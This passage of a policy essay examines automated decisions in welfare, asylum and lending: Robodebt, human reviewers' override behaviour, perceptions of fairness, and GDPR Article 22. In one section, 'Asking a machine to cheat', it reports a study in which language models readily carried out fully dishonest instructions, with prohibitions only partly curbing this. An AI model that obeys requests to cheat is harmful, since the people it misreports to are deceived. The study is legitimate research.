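Machine learning explains very little of these failures. Anyone with the payslips and a calculator could have found the error in the fruit packer's debt, and a clerk could have applied Michigan's rule about unanswered questionnaires from a paper file. The responsibility gap was also small, because lawyers had foreseen the legal problem with Robodebt before it began and officials could have ended the scheme whenever they chose. The Dutch risk model was harder to understand, but anyone could see that reclaiming €11,000 over €100 was unjust without understanding the model.

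These cases therefore give a good deal of support to people who blame institutions. Ministers wanted savings and a tough line on fraud, managers ignored staff who objected, and in Australia officials misled one another and the ombudsman. Dutch judges upheld the harshest rule for years, and software played no part in their rulings. A government that behaved this way with paper files would also have harmed people.

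Doing the work by hand would probably have harmed fewer people, though, and critics of automation are right about that. At 20,000 cases a year, Australian officials would have needed two decades to pursue 400,000 people. They would also have phoned some employers and discovered that many of the debts didn't exist. The scheme was supposed to save money by skipping that work, so it makes little sense to treat the missing check as a mistake separate from the software. Automation also changed what happened when people didn't reply. An official who gets no reply still has to decide what to do next, whereas the programs in Australia and Michigan went straight to a debt or a finding of fraud.

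The inquiries did hold people responsible, mostly senior ones. In Australia, the blame fell on senior officials and ministers, although Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone would suggest that junior staff would take it. The findings came years after the harm, and only after lawyers, journalists or politicians had shown that thousands of individual complaints had the same cause.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies open their algorithms to independent experts and that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions. The government accepted its recommendations at least in principle, but in November 2026 Australia still had no general law on automated decisions by government. A private member's bill was before parliament, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news agency report.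 The report also describes a warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, about a tool that determines how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates what they need, and assessors aren't allowed to correct it.

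## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

Letting assessors correct the Australian home-care tool would help older people only if the assessors noticed its mistakes and left its good results alone. Researchers have tested whether reviewers can do this in bail courts, child-welfare offices and lending. They can't easily test it on asylum claims, because nobody knows for certain which claimants are refugees. Conclusions about asylum caseworkers therefore have to rely largely on studies of people in other jobs.

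### What an override rate hides

An agency can easily count how often its staff override a machine, but the count may be a poor measure of their independence. Suppose four offices use the same tool, which gets 900 of every 1,000 cases right.

| Office | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 10 | 50 | 140 |
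| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| D | 300 | 90 | 210 | 220 |

Offices A and B override the machine equally often, but review removes 40 errors in A and adds 40 in B. Office C overrides so rarely that it looks like a rubber stamp, yet it does better than B. Reviewers in office D catch nine-tenths of the machine's errors but still leave more than twice as many errors as the machine would have made alone. The override rate doesn't show whether review helps, because that depends on whether reviewers correct more outputs than they spoil, as the break-even formula showed.

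Agreement with the machine is just as hard to interpret. A reviewer who accepts a recommendation may have followed it blindly or reached the same conclusion herself. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what she would have decided without the tool.

An average can also hide unequal treatment. If a tool recommends loans for 200 men and 200 women, and an underwriter overturns 10 of the men's approvals and 40 of the women's, his overall override rate is an unremarkable 12.5%. Yet the women are four times as likely as the men to lose a loan the tool recommended.

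People sometimes disagree about what the correct decision is. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines the EU law that requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and points out that overseers have to protect people's fundamental rights as well as check accuracy. In hiring, a system's developer and the employer using it may define fairness differently, so overriding the system could be right under one definition and wrong under the other.

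Poland's experience shows that a low rate can mean little. From 2014, its job centres used a computer-based interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports that 2% of people fell into the first profile, 65% into the second and 33% into the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile, which reduced their chances of assistance.

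Clerks could change a profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. In the government's own evaluation, however, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Clerks may have accepted the results, even if they didn't trust them, because challenging them took too much effort. They could also have influenced the result without an override. The interview question about the main obstacle to finding work offered 22 set answers, and a clerk who helped someone choose a different one might have changed the profile without leaving any record of disagreement.

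### How advice sways people who often reject it

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a biased tool. They began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who added up numbers for five minutes. The participants also received a sum of money that tripled in value and decided how much of it to give back to the lender.

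The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. In the summer of 2023, they asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals to choose between pairs of these "applicants", as if hiring or lending. Each professional made 12 choices and earned more by picking someone who added quickly or repaid generously. About a third chose without a model's help. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. The rest saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality.

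The professionals chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the gap between the grades was fairly wide. They followed the biased model as readily as the fair one. Most would have earned more by following either model every time, though the models were trained on the same 528 people and would probably do worse with new applicants.

Although professionals often rejected the models' advice, it still affected whom they favoured. Those who chose alone favoured women, those with the fair model showed no gender bias, and those with the generic model favoured men. A small shift in choices is enough to produce this difference. Suppose a manager choosing between a man and a woman picks the man 47 times in 100 when he decides alone, and 53 times when a model recommends the man. He has gone from favouring women to favouring men, even though he still rejects the model's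 recommendation nearly half the time.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe their participants as showing algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. That description fits the 55% figure, but it could lead readers to conclude wrongly that the biased model was harmless. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality.

Advice can have a much larger effect when the candidates are otherwise equal. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen equally qualified job candidates with and without a simulated AI system. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they worked alone or with a neutral system. When the system favoured one race, they chose its preferred candidates up to 90% of the time.

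Reviewers might also follow advice selectively, accepting it when it fits a stereotype and rejecting it when it doesn't. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this in three Dutch experiments, described in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert.

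The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern, though other writers sometimes cite the work as proof that civil servants behave the same way. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this experiment shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That's plausible, but the civil servants may also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways. None of the three experiments found that people trusted an algorithm more than a human expert.

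A tool can change people's decisions even if they never disagree with its estimates. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, separate two steps in a decision. An official first estimates a risk, such as the chance that someone will default on a government home-improvement loan. She then decides whether that risk is worth taking, given that the loans exist to help people on low incomes. Supporters of risk scores generally assume that a score improves the first step without affecting the second.

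Green and Chen tested this assumption with 2,140 Americans recruited online, who were neither officials nor judges. Seeing risk scores made their predictions more accurate. But in the loan task, people who saw a score were less willing to lend than people who perceived the same risk without seeing one. This held at every level of perceived risk and cut the aid they gave by 8.3%. In the bail task, participants who saw a score reacted more strongly to increases in risk, and the racial gap in detention widened by 1.9%.

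An auditor who checked only the predictions would have recorded an improvement and missed that the loan programme had become less generous. Override rates would not have revealed this change either, and nobody had voted for it. The participants had no professional experience and were not judging real applicants, so these percentages shouldn't be applied directly to loan officers. However, Green and Chen cite evidence that judges and finance professionals are prone to many of the same biases.

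### What the reviewer knows

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, tested whether staff would correct a tool's errors, in a way no researcher could ethically have arranged. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20 by the likelihood that a child would later be taken into care or reported again. If the estimated risk of removal from home was high enough, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. For a time, the tool received wrong information about some families, often zeros in place of their records, so it displayed the wrong score.

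*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with those the tool should have shown in a sample of 11,802 reports. Staff investigated 66% of the cases marked as mandatory and 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake, so they were somewhat more willing to resist the tool when it was wrong.

Staff did much better with scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, against about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the families under investigation and opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, but for only 15% of the others. The staff seem to have recognised real need that the displayed scores did not reflect.

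De-Arteaga and colleagues count a score as wrong if it differs from what the tool would have calculated with the right data, but a correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a family. Most of the errors were small. Still, these were trained people deciding real cases, and the tool influenced which families they investigated, though they did not follow it blindly. They also did not seem to follow its mandatory flags less often for one race or for families in richer neighbourhoods.

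The staff had heard the call and could look up the family's records in the county's own system, where the missing facts were still recorded correctly. They had also learned to do the job before there was a score.

Bail judges also have information that an algorithm lacks, since they can see the defendant and hear from lawyers, but most seem to use it poorly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in an American city who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Courts never learn what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers developed a statistical method to measure the judges' accuracy without those outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on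 both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges appeared to make more use of relevant private information and to overreact less to striking events. For example, a judge overreacts if he turns strict for a month after someone he released is arrested for a violent crime, since he has learned very little about the next defendant. Accuracy isn't all that matters in a bail decision, and a judge may knowingly release a slightly riskier defendant who has a baby at home. But it's hard to believe that such considerations explain why most judges' overrides were no better than chance.

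An experiment with one judge gives some support to this gloomy picture. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how the judge received risk scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases and decided the rest without them. The recommendation was either to demand cash bail or to release the defendant on a signature. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Other judges might respond differently, but because the cases were selected at random, the result can't be explained by the judge getting help mainly in the harder ones.

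Evidence from lending shows more clearly when private information is useful. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with an American company that scores business customers for their suppliers, who act as lenders because they deliver goods and wait for payment. The company's model predicted late payment and recommended a credit limit for each customer. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the 428 suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the limit based on their own knowledge.

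Customers of suppliers with the slider paid better and had stronger credit scores afterwards. The improvement in credit risk came entirely from very opaque private firms, which had neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For other customers, the model could apparently get what it needed from public sources, so the supplier's knowledge didn't improve the results. Suppliers' knowledge will presumably help with fewer firms as models become able to use more kinds of data.

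The experiment was short. It also compared more discretion with less, rather than people with machines, because suppliers without a slider could still depart from the recommended limit. Costello also sat on the scoring company's advisory board. But newer research on another kind of lending supports the same conclusion. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined a fintech company whose loan officers decide small-business applications after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more profit when a decision used more soft information, and less when their interests conflicted with the company's.

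### What it costs to disagree

A reviewer who spots a mistake may leave it uncorrected if she would suffer for correcting it. Bail judges worry most about releasing someone who goes on to commit a terrible crime. If a tool recommended the release, part of the blame falls on the tool. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found signs of this by comparing Kentucky cases with and without a recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduces the harm a mistake does to the judge, apart from any information it gives him about the defendant.

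In Kentucky, protection from blame worked in defendants' favour. It could work against applicants in an office where the tool recommended refusal and a caseworker expected trouble for granting a claim that later looked weak. Nor does it overcome every judge's caution. Green and Chen report that judges across the United States have overridden recommendations for release so often that detention rates stayed much higher than reformers expected.

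De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed.

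The two findings are compatible because voters hear about defendants who commit crimes while on bail but almost never about those jailed needlessly. Elections therefore held judges accountable only for releasing the wrong people, so they avoided that mistake. Asylum caseworkers face a similar imbalance if their managers count decisions but rarely check their quality, as Tuckett's inspectors found in some offices.

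Reviewers may also accept recommendations to save time. The research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review suggests that complicated tasks and time pressure make people rely too heavily on decision-support tools. Rejecting a recommendation often takes longer than accepting it, as it reportedly does with the Home Office's IPIC tool, so a clerk with 20 people in the waiting room has a motive to accept even if she thinks the tool is useless.

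Commercial incentives can make an override look like a mistake when it isn't one. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with Costello's slider took on worse credit risks than those without it, but their future sales also rose more. They may have accepted some bad debts to win business, a trade-off that a model trained only to predict late payment would never recommend. Whether a bank counted such decisions as errors could depend on whether it judged its underwriters on defaults or on sales.

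### Feedback and first impressions

People can learn when to distrust a tool only if they find out when it was wrong. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen gave online participants a risk score, presented in different ways, and asked them to predict outcomes in bail and lending cases. Participants predicted more accurately with nearly every version of the score than without it. But with every version, they couldn't judge how accurate they or the score had been, and they relied on the score as much when it performed badly as when it performed well.

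Participants also showed racial bias in how they used the tool. In an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, participants were 36.4% more likely to put a defendant's risk above the tool's estimate if he was Black, and 21.5% less likely to put it below. These adjustments would have produced biased decisions even if the tool had no racial bias. Findings like these led Ben Green to conclude, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), that people usually misjudge when to depart from an algorithm's advice.

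In follow-up interviews, professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained of the same lack of feedback. They said they couldn't tell whether their own choices or the AI system's had turned out well, and they wanted guidance on when to override the system. A loan officer can at least look up how last year's borrowers did, but an asylum caseworker gets almost no such feedback.

Some people defer to a tool too much and others too little, so urging them to question it could help one office and harm another. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports on a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information-systems researcher at Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were urged to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. Those officers had presumably been too trusting. The same advice would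 probably have hurt the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study, who were already ignoring recommendations that would have earned them money.

It may also matter whether a reviewer decides before seeing the machine's output. If she records her own answer first, the machine can't influence it, and comparing it with her final answer shows how much the output changed her mind. But a first opinion can also make her judge the advice poorly. In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock policing system. The officers trusted and followed those that agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations did not increase their trust. An officer who accepts only advice he already agrees with avoids automation bias but gains nothing from the tool.

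### When the machine supplies the evidence

Most of these studies concern tools that add a score or recommendation to a file the reviewer can still consult, whereas a language model's summary can take the place of the file. The Home Office's summarisation tool doesn't recommend an outcome, so a caseworker has nothing to override. To measure her independence, the Home Office would have to count something else, such as how often her decisions rely on parts of the transcript that the summary omits.

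Psychologists distinguish two kinds of automation bias error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output despite contrary evidence, as when a hotline worker investigates a family only because of a faulty score. An omission error is missing something because the machine didn't flag it. A bad summary can cause either, but an invented statement at least gives the caseworker something to check against the transcript. If the summary drops the one sentence that explains why a woman changed her story, the caseworker sees no sign on the screen that it is missing.

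Judges' and bankers' resistance to algorithmic predictions offers little reassurance that caseworkers will correct machine-written summaries. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on algorithm aversion mostly involves forecasts, such as whether a defendant will return to court, where everyone knows the machine will sometimes be wrong. Automation bias appears more often in tasks where people could look up the answer, such as reading a cockpit's instruments. Checking a summary is the second kind of task, because the answer is in the transcript. So a caseworker who would dispute a predicted risk of persecution might still accept a summary without checking it.

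The Allegheny staff caught many cases in which the tool had understated the danger, but the tool showed them only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider what might have happened if it had also displayed the facts behind the score. Staff might have noticed the false zeros and reported the fault, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped looking at the original records, which would have made them more prone to omission errors. The researchers couldn't test either possibility, but the second closely resembles what critics fear from interview summaries.

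A caseworker who conducted the interview has the same advantage as a hotline worker who took the call, but one who inherits the file from a colleague does not. The Allegheny staff had also assessed families without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later would resist the tool as they did. If Home Office caseworkers keep leaving at the recent rate, within about two years most of the people checking the summaries may never have decided a claim without one.

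## How applicants and officials respond when a machine decides

Even if reviewers caught every mistake a machine made, applicants might still feel that nobody had listened to them. Officials might also care less about people they know mainly through summaries and scores. Experiments bear on both worries, but very few participants had anything at stake in an asylum claim or a loan.

Most of the experiments on applicants measure how fair a procedure seems, not whether it is fair. An applicant can leave an interview reassured by a caseworker who never reads her transcript.

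### Refused by a computer

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked 19 people in a British city to discuss invented cases in which a computer had decided against someone, for example by refusing a loan or a promotion or freezing a bank account. The title comes from a participant who objected that the system had ignored a man's actual ability. Another complained of "no sense of negotiation", and a third called the computer rude.

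Others didn't mind. One man thought it fair to refuse a loan to someone who earned too little, because the explanation showed how much more income the applicant would have needed. Another participant found it hard to say whether a computer had been fair when it was only following someone's instructions.

A computer made every decision in the study, so the interviews can't show that people would have preferred a refusal from a person. A bank clerk who has to apply a cut-off doesn't negotiate either. Binns and colleagues also dropped a survey question about whether people could express their views, partly because it made little sense to participants judging an imaginary computer. The interviews are good evidence of what bothers people about automated decisions, but not of how many applicants feel unheard.

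In a follow-up, 325 online participants each saw one style of explanation or none, and the style made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. Another 65 people compared four explanations of the same decision. They were least happy with the one that pointed to a similar past customer, and tended to prefer the one that said what would have changed the result. Refused borrowers usually get one explanation from one lender, so the first result is probably closer to their experience.

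### A hearing before an algorithm

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) compared machines with people. Each of 1,710 Americans read a story about John Smith, who wants a refund for a $2,500 camera, release on bail, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He loses in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether the decider was a person or an algorithm, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decider reached the result. At an algorithmic hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the story said this let the algorithm evaluate his credibility and emotions.

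On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. The gap was 0.35 points for the camera and 0.56 for the prison sentence, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58. The average ratings in that experiment work out as follows:

| | No hearing | Hearing |
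|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

A hearing raised the ratings of both, so participants didn't think it was pointless to talk to a machine. But an algorithm that held a hearing still scored lower than a human judge who didn't. It caught up only when it also reached its decision in a way people could follow, and then only with a human judge who offered neither a hearing nor a clear decision. (The groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a remaining gap of about 0.2 points.)

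This is encouraging for automated lending, where the alternative may be a clerk who never meets the applicant and can't explain her score. An online system that let her put her case and showed her what counted against her might well seem fairer. But an asylum claimant in Britain usually already gets a human interview. If asylum followed the same pattern, replacing it with a machine hearing would be like moving from 4.95 to 4.30.

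Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also examined why people preferred the human judge. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy explained 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness 27%. Whether the judge understood John's perspective explained 12%, and whether John felt he had a chance to voice his arguments explained only 2%. They conclude that the preference for humans could shrink or even reverse if algorithms prove more accurate.

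That may be right, but the 2% doesn't show that being heard is unimportant. The estimates assume that nothing the researchers failed to account for influenced both these beliefs and the fairness ratings, which the researchers say they cannot verify. Participants also rated fairness first, so some may have chosen their later answers to justify that rating. And the question about thoroughness was whether the judge had considered all the relevant facts, which is a large part of being heard, since a claimant can speak at length and still have her explanation ignored.

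### A human name on the decision

People may prefer a human judge but still be satisfied with one who does very little. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested procedures in which a person consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. Across two experiments with 7,651 participants, adding this person eliminated the fairness gap between human and AI judges, even when the person barely scrutinised the recommendation.

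The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a bad algorithm look legitimate. If the public is as satisfied with an official who clicks "confirm" as with one who spends an hour on the file, a government that mainly wants to reassure people has little reason to pay for the hour. In that case, surveys of public confidence also can't show whether human review is doing anything useful.

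Adding a person closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. Perhaps people who expect less fairness from human judges find a human reviewer less reassuring, though this is a guess. A result that holds for the average American may not hold for the people a particular system judges most often.

In *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, Henning and Langenbach found that giving reasons also helps. Their 4,250 participants rated public decisions as fairer when reasons were given, whether a person or a machine had decided. But the reasons a language model gives may have little to do with its result, so an agency could get higher fairness ratings by adding them without making better decisions.

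### Good news and bad news

The preference for humans also depends on whether the decision is favourable. In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues report ten studies of how consumers react to decisions about themselves. Contrary to managers' predictions, people were less pleased when an algorithm accepted them than when a person did, but the difference was smaller for refusals.

*How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, uses a loan application as its example. A borrower approved by a loan officer can tell herself that someone recognised her merits, which is harder if a program approved her. A borrower who is refused protects her self-esteem by blaming the decision-maker. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton, in *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms*, that people do this "no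 matter who or what made the decision".

This seems to conflict with the John Smith experiments, where every decision was a refusal and participants still preferred a human. The difference may be that those participants were judging how a court had treated a stranger, while Yalcin and colleagues asked people about decisions that affected them personally. Someone who has just been refused a loan may be equally angry with the bank whether a person or a machine decided, while an onlooker is freer to think about procedure. If so, opinion polls may exaggerate how much refused borrowers mind that a machine decided, though this wouldn't show that the refusals were fair.

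The finding about acceptances suggests that people who receive automatic residence permits in Norway may be slightly less pleased than if an official had approved their applications. But few would probably choose to wait longer just to have an official decide. Asylum may be different, because a woman who has described her torture might want to know that somebody believed her, and she couldn't learn that from an automatic grant.

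### Asking a machine to cheat

Handing work to a machine may make it easier for officials to do things they would hesitate to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using tasks that rewarded cheating. In one, people could earn more by reporting a higher die roll than the one they saw, and some of them delegated the reporting to a machine.

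Participants sought more cheating when they didn't have to request it explicitly. For example, they could train the machine on honest or dishonest reports, or set it a goal somewhere between honesty and profit. This happened whether they chose to delegate or had to. One participant who could give written instructions told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added that earning a bit more wouldn't make them too sad.

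Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions for language models and for human agents. People did not always ask the models to cheat more than they asked the humans, but the models tested were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

Unlike participants in the die-roll task, a caseworker who reads an AI summary earns nothing extra by refusing the claim and isn't asking the software to lie. The task also involves no frightened person, so it measures willingness to cheat for money rather than concern for someone else. It therefore doesn't show that summaries make caseworkers callous.

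The experiment more closely resembles the position of managers. A bank executive can tell a pricing system to maximise profit without having to tell anyone to overcharge customers who don't shop around. The finding about obedience also applies, because a clerk who receives a cruel instruction may object or quietly make exceptions. However, the experiment is a poor match for Robodebt, whose software applied an explicit rule.

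### Discrimination without a culprit

Onlookers may also react less strongly to harm caused by a machine. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies on gender discrimination in hiring for *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, because they thought the algorithm lacked a prejudiced motive. The effect also appeared among tech workers in Norway who said they knew more about AI.

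Participants were less likely to find a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. They also gave the company less credit if an algorithm, rather than a person, had reduced inequality. Bigman and colleagues suggest that weaker outrage at algorithmic discrimination could make it harder to organise against discrimination.

The explanation about motives is uncertain. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. It was a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than the eight studies, but Bigman worked on both.

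Weaker outrage would matter for accountability because people who shrug off a computer error are less likely to demand an explanation. But Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal eventually made many people angry, mostly with ministers and officials. Bigman's team similarly found that participants were more outraged when they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexism had created the algorithm. Accountability is probably most at risk early on, while a mistake still looks like a technical fault and nobody knows who chose the system.

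### Kind words and the power to act on them

Bloom argues that people feel most for those who resemble them. If he is right, software might seem a better source of empathy than people, because it doesn't get tired and can give a farmer the same patient reply as a student activist.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) describes nine studies, with 6,282 participants, of how people value empathic replies. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. People rated identical messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they believed the author was human. They gave lower ratings to supposedly human replies if they suspected that AI had helped. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, some participants were willing to wait days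 or weeks for a human response rather than get one from a chatbot immediately.

The preference came mainly from messages that emphasised shared feeling and care. This makes sense, because a program might identify why someone is upset, but a reader who thinks it can't feel upset for her has no reason to believe its expressions of shared feeling. The label seems to matter more for affective than cognitive empathy.

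*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, finds that people rate AI's wording as more empathic than human wording, but rate a text lower when they think AI wrote it. An asylum office that used AI to write kinder letters would therefore benefit most by hiding that AI wrote them. That would be deceptive, and claimants who suspected it would probably also trust letters from real caseworkers less.

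A kind message is also a small part of what critics of automation want. Suppose the woman from Kent explains that she gave two dates for her arrest because she was converting from another calendar. A chatbot could reply that the arrest must have been painful to talk about, which might comfort her. A caseworker who understood her could ask which calendar she meant, check the conversion and stop treating the discrepancy as a lie, and she could get asylum as a result. Rubin and colleagues studied the value of comforting replies like the chatbot's.

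Software might also be able to help with the question. If an applicant's explanation changed a model's assessment of her claim, the model would be responding to what she said, whether or not it felt anything. Someone would still need the authority to act on the new assessment.

Warm wording could do harm if it made a poor procedure seem better than it was. An applicant who feels understood may be slower to look for mistakes in her file. None of these studies tested this, but the worry is reasonable given how easily a nominal human reviewer reassured people.

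### The people nobody asked

It is hard to find any study that asks asylum seekers about a real automated decision, or that compares borrowers refused by a bank's software with borrowers refused by its staff. Some of Binns's participants had experience of applying for loans, including six of the 19 interviewees and a quarter of the 325 people online, but they were judging invented refusals, with nothing to lose and no way to appeal. The John Smith experiments used samples meant to represent the American public rather than asylum seekers.

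It isn't clear which way these samples mislead. A woman whose own government tortured her may distrust every official and prefer a machine. Another may be unable to describe a rape until she sees that the person in front of her believes her. Someone who could be deported might care only about the result, or might care far more about being heard than a volunteer reading about a camera.

Researchers in Britain would face an additional difficulty, because the Home Office doesn't tell claimants about the AI summaries. A researcher who told them would be studying their reaction to finding out as well as to the summary itself.

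The evidence about caseworkers is no better. In the Home Office's pilots and Tuckett's survey, they answered questions about speed, accuracy and productivity, but apparently nobody checked whether those who used summaries paid less attention to claimants as people. Targets and inexperience could also blunt their concern, so a fair test would compare caseworkers under the same pressure, some with the tool and some without. The 2024 pilot could have included a simple version of this test, for example by asking both groups a week later what each claimant feared. Now that every caseworker has the tool, the Home Office would have to take it away from some to run that comparison.

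## Legal rights to a human reviewer and to reasons

A claimant who never learns that software summarised her interview can't ask anyone to check the summary. Her legal rights to be told and to have a person review the decision depend mostly on how much of it the software made.

Lawmakers restricted automated decisions long before language models existed. A French law of 1978 barred courts from judging someone's behaviour solely by automated processing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*), and a European directive of 1995 extended the idea to other decisions. The current version is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

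### The EU's ban and its exceptions

Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on a person. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect, and refusing them an online loan has a similarly significant one. EU regulators read the article as a ban, so an organisation that makes such a decision without a valid exception breaks the law even if nobody complains.

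The exceptions are wide. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards, so her rights can differ between countries. An organisation may use sensitive information, such as a person's health or ethnicity, in an automated decision only with her explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

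She can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice interpreted this as an explanation of the procedure the company actually applied to her data. In May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply such an explanation, according to Rijo. But the GDPR guarantees this information only for decisions that Article 22 covers.

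In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the ban, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) puts the fine at almost 2% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025.

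Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, so a driver who lost his income overnight waited more than three and a half years for a regulator to find that Uber had broken the law. In *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*, Biçer (2026) reports that Uber called the fine disproportionate and said people now take part in these decisions. How much this helps drivers depends on what those people do.

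The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. A lender that relies on the contract exception must currently show that automating the decision is necessary. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) warns in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that, under the proposal, necessity would depend on how a company has designed its service. A lender that promised instant answers could then argue that only software can provide them.

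National governments seem to have resisted changing Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of European digital-rights groups, reports that an early compromise text in the Council, where they negotiate, removed the changes to the article's structure. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Neither Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists a change to Article 22 among its main points. Negotiations with the European Parliament can start only once it has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the existing article still applies.

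### Britain drops the general ban

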